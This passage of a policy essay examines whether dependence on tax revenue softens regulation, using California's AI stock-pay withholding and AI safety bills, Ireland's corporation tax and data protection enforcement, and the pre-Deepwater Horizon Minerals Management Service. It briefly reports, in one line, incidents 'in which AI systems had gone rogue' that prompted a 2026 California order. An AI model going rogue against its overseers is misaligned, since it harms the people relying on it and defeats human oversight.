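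Chas Alamo, who produces the estimates, told CalMatters that the boost came from "a relatively small number of employees." California already relies heavily on its richest residents because its tax rates rise steeply with income. In 2023 the top 1 percent, about 176,000 tax returns, paid nearly 37 percent of personal income tax. In 2021, when share prices were booming, they paid 50 percent.

Ordinary jobs have contributed little to the growth. In December 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office reported that withholding on everything except the large technology companies' stock units was growing by about 8 percent a year, although employment was flat and total pay was rising by only 2 percent. It suspects that the stock market explains much of the difference in ways it can't yet measure. If so, the 13 percent figure understates how much California relies on share prices.

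### What a market fall would do to the budget

Unlike the federal government, California has to pass a balanced budget. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, calls the AI boom an apparent speculative bubble and deliberately uses a revenue forecast below the recent trend. It projects a $2 billion deficit at the end of the 2027-28 fiscal year. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that the gap would grow to $15 billion a year by 2028-29, or to $35 billion if the market crashed in 2027. The state's reserves and borrowing capacity would not cover the larger deficit.

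Lower tax revenue from stock pay would account for only part of that damage. If share prices at the ten companies halved, the state would lose about $7 billion a year in withholding, roughly a third of the $20 billion difference between the two forecasts. Investors would also report smaller capital gains. Tax on capital gains brought the General Fund $36 billion in 2021 but only $12.7 billion in 2023, after the market fell.

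The governor's forecasters expected that if share prices fell by more than 20 percent in 2026 and stayed down through the year, revenue would be $25 billion to $30 billion below forecast over three fiscal years, even without a recession. The Legislative Analyst's Office considered the crash in internet shares that began in 2000 a better parallel, and its *2026-27 May Revision Initial Comments* (2026) put the shortfall from a repeat at $100 billion.

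Losses like these would quickly affect public services. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, told Yu that closing even the $15 billion gap would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019-20, including health coverage for undocumented adults. The alternative would be a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners. Schools and community colleges could also lose funding. The state constitution guarantees them a minimum share of the General Fund, generally about 40 percent, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Betting on the bubble*. If that share held, a $20 billion revenue loss would lower their minimum by $8 billion.

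The state could limit the damage by saving more of the money. Its constitution already requires it to put part of any unusually high capital gains revenue into a reserve or use it to pay down debt. But Capitol Weekly's *Newsom betting big on AI* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's January 2026 budget relied on a three-year, $42 billion windfall from the AI boom and still proposed suspending required deposits to reserves, as the state had done in the previous couple of years. The final budget used AI revenue to delay large cuts to health care, according to Yu. That made patients' care depend on the boom continuing. Saving the money would have made a fall in share prices easier to absorb and given officials less reason to fear an AI rule that might cause one.

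### The SB 1047 veto and the laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI from causing catastrophes such as attacks on power grids. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models they controlled, and hire independent auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm.

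Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and so would impose strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

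Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom's veto message had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The bill's omission of smaller models seems a poor reason for a veto, because leaving large models unregulated doesn't make small ones safer.

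A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to release a safety report with each new model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

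SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had therefore accepted the feature he had criticized most prominently. The bigger change was that SB 53 does not require independent audits or the ability to shut a model down. The state still has to judge most risks from what developers choose to publish.

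That pattern would fit a governor who wanted to protect valuable companies, but he had also received new advice by then. When he announced the veto, he also said that a group of experts would help the state design AI rules. Their June 2025 report recommended more public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and these measures became the core of SB 53.

California's rules became stricter in 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognized system for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047 amid alarm over incidents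 in which AI systems had gone rogue. Newsom also signed a law that requires companies to check who is buying synthetic genes, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Another new law requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, which could give the state better evidence about its labor tax base.

California added rules while stock pay rose from about 10 percent of withholding in the year of the veto to about 13 percent in 2026, so more revenue did not simply lead to weaker rules. The rules might have been stricter if the state had needed the money less, but this is hard to test because no other state has so many AI companies to compare. The 2026 order at least suggests that alarming incidents can prompt the state to act even when its budget relies on the industry.

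### Whether revenue influenced the decisions

In his veto message, Newsom never mentions taxes or the budget, but he does say that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. At a technology conference shortly before the veto, he said he wanted to maintain the state's "dominance" and innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Neither remark shows that he was thinking about revenue, though if he was, he would have had little reason to say so in a message about public safety.

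State officials knew that the money mattered. The first estimate of tax withholding on stock pay came out the year before the veto, and in late 2024 GovTech reported that income tax revenue would end the year 20 percent higher than two years earlier. But there is no sign that anyone in the governor's office weighed this money against the bill.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose members have included Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, has drawn the clearest link between the budget and regulation. After the veto, its technology policy director, Todd O'Boyle, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom was well aware that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for the state's social safety net. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at the group, later made the same point to CalMatters, which was reporting the view that California should help the sector, partly by not overregulating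 it. These statements show the industry using the state's dependence as an argument. O'Boyle also made a claim about the governor's thinking, but he is a lobbyist, not Newsom or a member of his staff.

Public services do rely on technology workers' taxes, but the argument also depends on the much weaker claim that a safety rule would substantially reduce those taxes. If a rule lowered share prices at the ten companies by 1 percent, the state would lose about $140 million a year in withholding on stock pay, less than 0.1 percent of General Fund revenue. Lost capital gains taxes would add to that, but a rule would have to cause something close to a market crash to threaten the safety net. Nobody has shown that SB 1047 would have caused one. A serious AI accident could also lower share prices, so the same argument supports some regulation.

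Companies could respond to a rule by moving employees out of California, and the state would lose the income tax those employees pay. But moving would not have exempted a developer from SB 1047 if it still did business in the state. Elon Musk, who had threatened to move companies out of California over other policies, supported the bill.

Very rich people sometimes leave a state over taxes. *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) estimates that, before the November 2026 vote on a proposal to take 5 percent of billionaires' wealth, publicly confirmed departures had already removed nearly 30 percent of the wealth it would tax. It also estimates that California's billionaires pay between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion a year in state income tax. A threat to leave can therefore be credible when a tax would cost someone billions of dollars, but it is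 less so when the burden is a safety plan and an annual audit that the company pays for.

Lobbying explains the veto at least as well as revenue does. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying California officials on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that many AI developers lobbied alongside the state's Chamber of Commerce. Newsom also had personal ties to the industry. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help him survive a recall election, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

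He may also have been protecting jobs. In California, that motive is especially hard to separate from a desire to protect revenue, because the employees whose jobs he would be protecting are the ones who pay the tax. But the AI boom has created few new jobs, so if officials were lenient in order to gain them, the leniency achieved little. CalMatters reports that employment in the Bay Area's information industry fell by 1.3 percent between September 2024 and August 2025.

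Many people expected Newsom to run for president, which could have influenced his decision on the bill either way. He had a reason to keep rich donors and senior Democrats on his side, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had warned that the bill would "kill California tech." But he would also need voters, and a 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

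Newsom's other decisions suggest a general enthusiasm for technology, with exceptions. He twice vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, where the state had much less tax revenue at stake. But he signed a 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for children, which Chamber of Progress opposed. Meta was a member of that group and one of the largest sources of stock pay withholding, so dependence on its employees' taxes did not stop him from regulating it. Investors may have worried less about a rule on children's feeds than about a rule on AI, so revenue could still have been a motive for the veto. On the available evidence, however, it was at most a minor one, less important than lobbying, doubts about the bill and his own views on innovation.

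California has also been willing to raise taxes on the technology sector during the boom. In May 2026, with revenue running $16.5 billion above projections, Newsom proposed a new tax on software (Bloomberg Government, *AI Cash Buoys Newsom Budget as He Pitches New Software Tax*, 2026). The June budget deal extended the sales tax to downloads of prewritten software, which is expected to raise about $900 million for the state (Stan, *California will tax downloaded software for the first time*, 2026). Stan also describes a separate ballot measure to save windfalls from AI companies' share listings.

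The software tax shows that dependence has not stopped the state from taxing the industry. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, since customers probably bear much of the cost and often use AI through a website without downloading anything. A government that needs money may also accept a new tax more readily than a rule that could lower share prices, because the tax helps the budget immediately.

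Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will inherit both the order for new AI safety rules and the forecast deficits. If share prices fall and the state then delays or weakens those rules, the timing would be better evidence of fiscal pressure than anything in the SB 1047 veto.

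## Ireland's corporate tax and its data protection regulator

Ireland depends on technology companies more heavily than California does. Apple and Microsoft alone paid Ireland almost €11 billion in corporation tax in 2024. Ireland also regulates how they and most of their large rivals handle personal data throughout the European Union, and critics have long argued that the tax revenue makes Ireland lenient. This claim is easier to test than the one about California, because data regulators from other European countries, whose governments get none of this tax, review Ireland's draft decisions and can overrule them.

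### Three very large taxpayers

Revenue, the Irish tax authority, publishes the total corporation tax paid by the ten highest-paying corporate groups, without naming them. In 2025 they paid €19.5 billion, or 59 percent of all corporation tax, according to Revenue's *Corporation Tax* (2026). The top ten's share was 32 percent in 2008, according to *Corporation tax* (2026) by Brian Cronin, an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog.

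Individual groups' tax payments are harder to work out because the companies publish too little about their Irish subsidiaries. Cronin's *More concentration, more risk* (2026) estimates that three groups paid 46 percent of corporation tax in 2024, or about €13 billion, and that the two technology companies among them paid almost 40 percent. Cronin concedes that the estimates are "much cruder than we would like." The Council does not name the companies, but The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* identifies them from public financial statements. Apple paid about €5.8 billion, Microsoft €4.8 billion and the drug company Eli Lilly €2.2 billion. Their total of €12.8 billion is close to Cronin's figure, though both calculations may rely on some of the same accounts.

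Corporation tax made up almost a third of Irish tax revenue in 2025. Its share is lower if social security contributions count as tax. On that basis, Ireland collected €126 billion in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). The three companies therefore supplied about a tenth of that total, and the two technology companies almost 9 percent.

The Department of Finance counts €20 billion of the corporation tax expected in 2026 as excess, meaning beyond what Ireland's own economy would explain. Without it, an expected surplus of about €9 billion would become a deficit of about €11 billion, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026). The government plans to spend most of the money. In February 2026 Cronin calculated that it would save one euro in eight of its corporation tax between 2026 and 2030, and by June the Council's figure was one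 in six. The Council expects the budget surplus to fall from 34 percent of corporation tax in 2025 to 4 percent in 2029, so the government will have to borrow to make some of its planned payments into savings funds.

Ireland's dependence on corporate tax is still growing. A new 15 percent minimum tax rate for large companies could bring in another €5 billion, and The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) reports record receipts for November.

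Cronin lists tighter regulation among the events that could sharply reduce the technology companies' profits. If a data protection order cut Apple's and Microsoft's Irish profits by 1 percent, the state would lose about €110 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of its tax revenue. But if one of them responded by moving its profits to another country, the state could lose around €5 billion.

### Why Ireland regulates for the rest of Europe

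The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue. Under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European office, instead of answering to every national regulator separately.

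Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have their main European offices in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead regulator. Low corporate tax helped attract many of these companies, and so helped bring Ireland both their tax revenue and the job of regulating them.

The lead regulator investigates a case, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators vote. The lead regulator must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling. Until a draft exists, the other regulators can do little except impose temporary measures in an emergency.

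The one-stop shop also weakens any threat to leave Ireland over data protection. A company that moved to another EU country would face the same law under a new lead regulator. If it closed its EU offices but kept its European customers, any national regulator in the EU could take action against it. The threat is credible only if Ireland enforces the law more leniently than other countries would. EDRi's *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU’s fightback* (2025), an article from a network of digital rights groups, argues that Ireland does and that this leniency helped attract the companies.

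### Staff, speed and fines

When Helen Dixon took charge of the Data Protection Commission in 2014, it had 27 staff and an office in Portarlington, a small town that Dixon says became the "butt of international jokes." It now has 295 staff and a new building in Dublin. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the budget as €29.12 million and records 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45 percent from 2024.

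Most of those cases are small. People complain, for example, that an employer won't hand over their records or that a neighbor's security camera points at their garden. The large inquiries take much longer, and the DPC finished four in 2025. One led to a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China. The other three concerned Irish public bodies, which were fined €773,000 in total. The law firm William Fry's *A record breaking year* reports that the DPC had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, the same number as a year earlier.

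Big cases often take years. A French organization complained about LinkedIn's targeted advertising in 2018, and the DPC fined the company €310 million in 2024. EDRi points out that by 2021 the DPC had issued decisions in only four of the 196 cases it was leading. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organization, found that 83 percent of the DPC's cross-border complaints ended in an "amicable resolution" between the company and the complainant. Such a resolution may suit someone who only wants a photograph deleted, but it does little about a practice that affects millions of users.

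More staff would probably help, and Ireland can easily afford them. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an extra €10 million for 2026 and received €3 million. Apple and Microsoft together paid the €7 million difference in corporation tax about every six hours in 2024. The regulator also said that the Department of Public Expenditure had ordered it to pause hiring for four to six weeks. The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, cited wider budgetary pressures, and there is no evidence that anyone restricted the budget to protect technology companies. Still, a government could weaken a regulator this way without interfering in its cases.

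The Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubts that money is the main problem, because by 2022 the Data Protection Commission's budget was among the five largest in Europe and close to the French regulator's. But the French regulator is the lead authority for far fewer of the largest technology companies.

The DPC looks much tougher when judged by its fines than by its speed. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reports a total of €1.15 billion for all of Europe's national data regulators that year, and the DPC's fines made up almost half of it. A large share is to be expected, because Ireland handles most of the biggest companies.

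Companies have paid less than €20 million of this money, under half a percent of the total, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*. They went to court over 13 of the 15 decisions the article covers, and the state can't collect a fine until the case ends. A rich company can therefore postpone payment for years at little cost. The delay is a weakness in the legal process rather than a sign that the DPC is lenient, since companies rarely fight penalties they consider lenient.

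### How often other regulators overruled Ireland

The best-known statistic against Ireland comes from ICCL's *5 years* (2023), which found that the Board had overruled 75 percent of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases and demanded tougher action. The Board had overruled only one other country, in a single case.

The 75 percent is six decisions out of eight. ICCL lowered it to 67 percent at the end of May 2023, after the Board added a decision to its public register, which fits six out of nine. Leaving out three decisions from January 2023 would lower the original figure to 60 percent, or three out of five, because the Board had overruled Ireland in each of them. The original report wrongly said this would raise the figure to 88 percent.

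ICCL also counted a decision as overruled whenever the Board issued a binding ruling on it, even if the Board changed only part of the draft. The comparison with other countries is also uneven, because Ireland's cases involve the largest companies and unsettled legal questions, which give other regulators more reason to object. But Luxembourg, the lead regulator for Amazon and PayPal, had no decisions overruled, so hosting large technology companies does not by itself lead to being overruled.

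The Board's changes are more revealing than the percentage. In the 2021 WhatsApp case, the DPC had proposed a fine of at most €50 million, and after the Board's ruling it imposed €225 million. In a case about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, the DPC had wanted to stop the transfers without imposing a fine. The Board told it to impose one, and in 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR penalty up to then.

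The table divides the DPC's fines on technology companies according to whether the Board issued a binding ruling first.

| Year announced | Fines after a Board ruling (€ million) | Fines without one (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 225 | 0 |
| 2022 | 405 | 282 |
| 2023 | 1,941 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 652 |
| 2025 | 0 | 530 |
| Total | 2,571 | 1,464 |

Almost two thirds of the DPC's fines by value came from cases in which the Board intervened. Some of those fines would have existed anyway, because the DPC had proposed penalties of its own. Pressure from other regulators added about €1.4 billion, roughly a third of all the DPC's fines, if we count only the Meta transfer fine and the increase in WhatsApp's fine. The full amount is probably higher, since the Board also demanded larger fines in other cases.

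The pattern changed after 2023. Over the next two years, the DPC imposed almost €1.2 billion in fines without a single Board ruling, and the other regulators supported the TikTok fine. The earlier rulings had settled some of the legal disputes and shown the DPC what the other regulators would accept. Its leadership also changed in early 2024, when Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland replaced Dixon.

Ireland grew more dependent on corporation tax as receipts almost doubled between 2021 and 2024, largely because the top three companies paid more. Over the same period, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) needed less pressure to impose large fines. If dependence on this revenue were the main cause of the DPC's leniency, its decisions should have become weaker. Dependence may still have made the DPC too cautious in the early years, and outside review may later have overcome that caution.

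### Independence, taxes and appointments

EU law requires data regulators to be independent. The DPC is funded by the national budget and keeps none of its fines, so it gains nothing from a large penalty and loses nothing directly if a company leaves. Fines go to the Irish treasury once a court confirms them. If every company lost its appeal, the state would receive about €4 billion, which gives it a small reason to favor strict enforcement. But Apple and Microsoft pay more than twice that in corporation tax every year.

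Dixon denies that the government ever pressured the DPC over its investigations. In remarks reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes ‘politicised’* (2025), she said the pressure was often greater when she investigated the government itself, as she did over a public services identity card. She blamed the slow pace partly on the huge amount of procedural work in each GDPR case. She has an interest in defending her record, but there is no known instruction to spare a company, which fits her account. Her account doesn't rule out quieter influence through budgets and appointments, or officials who knew what the country needed without being told.

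She also complained that some meetings with other European regulators were "extremely unpleasant" because people criticized Ireland's tax regime and its data protection in the same breath. Some of those regulators came from countries that lose tax revenue when companies book profits in Ireland. That gave their governments a separate grievance, so a vote against Ireland is not neutral proof that it was too soft.

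Ireland's tax policy gives the clearest sign that it wanted to protect its relationship with a large taxpayer. In 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple an illegal advantage and ordered it to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from the company. The Irish government fought the order alongside Apple until the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024. Apple paid about €14 billion, including interest. Ireland had argued that it treated Apple like any other company, and it may have believed this. It also had a strong financial reason to resist, because its low-tax model depended on companies trusting that it would stand by their tax arrangements.

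No comparable evidence exists for data protection. Of the 15 enforcement decisions that The Irish Times covers, 11 concerned companies that Meta owns, and none concerned Apple, the largest taxpayer. That may be because Meta makes its money from advertising based on personal data, while Apple mainly sells devices. The €310 million fine was on LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, the second-largest taxpayer and so one of the companies whose departure would cost Ireland the most tax revenue.

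Appointments from industry are a separate concern. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook in Ireland and later for WhatsApp, joined the DPC as a commissioner. Someone with that background may know how the companies work and where they hide problems, but may also sympathize with former colleagues or hope to return to the industry. Her appointment came too late to explain the disputed decisions of 2020 to 2023, and she is one of three commissioners. It could matter more in future cases against Meta, which the DPC has fined more than any other company.

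### Inquiries into Grok and other AI systems

The DPC is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies, so it also decides how they may use Europeans' personal data to train AI. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used people's posts to train its AI model, Grok. In 2026 it opened another inquiry into X, over people using Grok to "undress" others in photographs, which brought its active large inquiries into the company to five.

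The DPC has also acted without waiting for an inquiry to finish. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI on information about other people that an AI agent called Grok Bot had gathered, and X confirmed that it had paused, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Such a request can protect people within days, whereas the LinkedIn case took six years. But a request sets no precedent, imposes no penalty, and gives other regulators no draft decision to vote on.

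These cases show that the DPC is willing to confront an AI developer, but they are a weak test of revenue dependence because X is not among Ireland's three largest taxpayers. An order that stopped Microsoft from selling an AI product in Europe would be a much better test.

The DPC's powers also cover only some of the risks from AI. It can investigate whether a company had a legal basis for using someone's messages in training, but it has no general mandate to find out whether the resulting model could help with a cyberattack. Even in data protection, court rulings can set back its enforcement. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that the DPC had to reconsider its order to stop TikTok sending data to China.

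### What outside review can and can't correct

The Board corrected low fines and disputed legal conclusions because its members had formal votes, could see the draft decision and had lawyers who understood the subject. They also had no Irish tax revenue to protect. California's enforcement of its AI rules has no similar check, because officials in other states have no vote on it.

Delay is much harder to correct. The lead regulator controls when an investigation begins, how broad it is and when the draft decision is issued. If the investigation takes five years, the company can continue the disputed practice in the meantime, and the final fine may be smaller than what the practice earned. A government that wanted to protect its corporate taxpayers could get most of what it wanted from a slow regulator, even if the Board eventually overruled it. There are innocent explanations for the DPC's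 delays, including complex cases and too few staff, but the Board can't easily tell whether these or reluctance caused a delay.

The Board also tried to widen some investigations, and the DPC resisted. When the Board told it to investigate Meta's use of sensitive personal data, the DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order a new inquiry. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025. The ruling strengthened outside review, but it came two years after the Board's instruction.

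Reviewers may also be too harsh. A regulator elsewhere in Europe loses nothing if a decision drives investment out of Ireland, so it may demand more than the law justifies. Courts provide a check on this, and the appeals over Meta's fines will show whether the Board asked for too much. If judges uphold most of the increases, that would be stronger evidence than the Board's votes alone that Ireland's original drafts were too lenient.

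For some newer laws, the EU has moved the main responsibility away from the host country. The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and its AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models. The Commission collects no Irish corporation tax and doesn't have to wait for a draft decision from the Irish regulator. But if the Commission is slow or lenient, no board of national regulators can vote to overrule it.

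## Offshore drilling and medicines as cases of regulators tied to industry money

Two American agencies have had much more direct ties to industry money than Ireland's data protection regulator, which neither collects companies' taxes nor is funded by their fees. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies for the US Treasury while it enforced safety rules on their drilling rigs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, charges those companies fees and spends the money on its own staff.

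### The Minerals Management Service

The federal government owns the seabed more than a few miles off the American coast. From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased parts of it to oil and gas companies, collected their payments and inspected their operations. A company usually paid a lump sum to win a lease at auction, then a yearly rent, and then a royalty, a share of the value of what it produced.

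Mulligan (2011), in *Case Study*, puts the agency's receipts at about $13 billion a year. Oil industry groups gave a figure of $22 billion for 2008 in a letter quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*. Even the higher figure was less than 1 percent of federal receipts that year, so the United States did not depend on this money the way Ireland depends on corporation tax.

The agency had roughly 1,600 employees. About 900 worked in its offshore program, but many of them handled leasing or environmental studies. In 2010 it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 oil and gas facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 54. Companies paid about $10 million a year in inspection fees, which covered 3 percent of the budget of the agency's immediate successor, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. That implies a budget of about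 $330 million, only part of which went to safety.

Research on oil spills received even less. Grist (2010) reports that the agency spent $129 million on it over 20 years while collecting $107 billion, or about 12 cents for every $100 it collected. Officials also had more to gain from leasing than from caution. In 1998 Chris Oynes, who ran the agency's Gulf office, won a presidential award after leasing a record number of drilling tracts.

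### What went wrong before Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the oil company BP and its contractors lost control of the Macondo well, off Louisiana. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf.

The National Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time. MMS had approved one of the nine, BP's plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed. If revenue contributed to the disaster, it therefore did so indirectly, by weakening the rules and inspections that might have prevented the companies' mistakes.

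The commission believed that this had happened. It described how years of political pressure for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits pushed MMS to put development ahead of safety. Under several administrations, the agency tried to make companies follow a documented safety management plan, but the industry objected, and the requirement came only after the disaster. MMS also proposed that companies report more accidents, but the White House budget office agreed with the companies that this would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

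Lobbying explains these two examples better than revenue dependence does. The companies complained about the cost of complying, and it isn't clear that either rule would have reduced royalties much.

The agency also had a serious misconduct problem. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on a program of about 50 employees that collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, nine of the 19 accused workers had taken gifts from the industry, such as trips and event tickets, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Three senior officials arranged consulting work for two retired colleagues despite restrictions on such work.

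Those employees handled revenue and did not inspect rigs. But a separate inspector general report from May 2010 found that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets, mostly before 2007. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

### Carrigan's objection to the capture explanation

In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation at George Washington University, argues that regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the agency's failure. His chapter appears in the same book as Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture.

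Part of Carrigan's argument concerns the agency's structure. MMS's revenue staff worked in Colorado, most of its offshore engineers and inspectors worked in Louisiana, and the two groups had trouble even sharing production data. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan suggests that regulation, if anything, interfered with revenue collection.

He also thinks MMS was doing what politicians and the public wanted. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 congressional hearings with MMS witnesses dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years there was only one hearing on regulation, mostly about drilling on land. From 1986 to 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote 34 reports on MMS's revenue collection, seven on its offshore management, and eight on both.

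Public opinion moved in the same direction. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans favored protecting the environment over economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said oil rigs "generally don't cause spills."

This evidence is convincing against the simplest explanation, that inspectors were lenient with companies because colleagues in the same agency collected their royalties, but less convincing against capture in general. The delayed safety plans and the abandoned reporting rule seem to fit Carpenter and Moss's test, because companies opposed both and got their way. Gallup's question was about the environment and growth, not the safety of wells, and someone who wants more drilling doesn't necessarily want riskier drilling. Lobbying may also help explain why Congress lost interest in regulation,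 a possibility that a count of hearings can't confirm or rule out.

Carrigan's figures also lend some support to the revenue explanation. When Congress's auditors write almost five reports on revenue for each one on offshore management, an agency's leaders can see that revenue problems will get them into trouble. But in 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases to encourage drilling. The waiver brought record lease sales in 1997 and 1998, which raised some money early, but the government gave up royalties on later production. Politicians seem to have wanted the oil at least as much as the revenue.

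Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, challenges the wider claim that competing missions caused regulatory disasters. Carrigan finds that federal agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average. One alternative explanation is that their work is hard to coordinate, and splitting them could make that problem worse.

### Splitting the agency and merging it again

In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS to be split into three bodies. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) safety. Norway and Britain had already separated leasing from safety.

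Carrigan considers the breakup largely symbolic. The revenue office had already been working separately. The leasing and safety bureaus, which formally separated in October 2011, kept their shared New Orleans office and computer system. Planners identified 49 ways the two would still depend on each other, and one official said staff could "walk down the hall" to resolve issues.

Other changes after the disaster were more substantial. New rules required more testing of blowout preventers, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, and made safety management plans mandatory. The administration also asked Congress for another $91 million for offshore oversight, including $25 million from higher inspection fees.

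More money did not immediately produce a capable regulator. SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray* summarizes an inspector general's report from before the leasing and safety bureaus separated. The report found that inspectors were overwhelmed and undertrained, and that their supervisors sometimes gave them too little support in resisting industry influence. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* found in 2012 that important challenges remained. In a later interview, GAO described constant restructuring at BSEE and environmental enforcement jobs that stayed empty even though Congress had provided money specifically to fill them.

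The worst accidents are so rare that it is hard to judge from the accident record whether the breakup worked. In the 35 years before 2010, companies spilled about 121,000 barrels in federal waters. By that measure, MMS looked successful until the Macondo well blew out.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged leasing and safety again, in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Under the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, revenue collection stays separate to avoid a conflict of interest. The document blames the 2010 disaster mainly on the companies' operational failures and says the merger will reduce duplication and improve safety. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), attributes the merger to a long-discussed search for efficiency rather than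 pressure from the oil industry. But Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that people who investigated the old system have warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

The warning seems reasonable, because one director will now oversee both leasing and safety under an order that also promotes the administration's "energy dominance" policy. But the separate bureaus gave only limited protection, since both answered to the same secretary. The National Commission had wanted a more independent safety agency within the department, with salaries similar to those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a technically qualified director serving a fixed term of five or six years. These measures would address both the political pressure that Carrigan emphasizes and the conflict over revenue.

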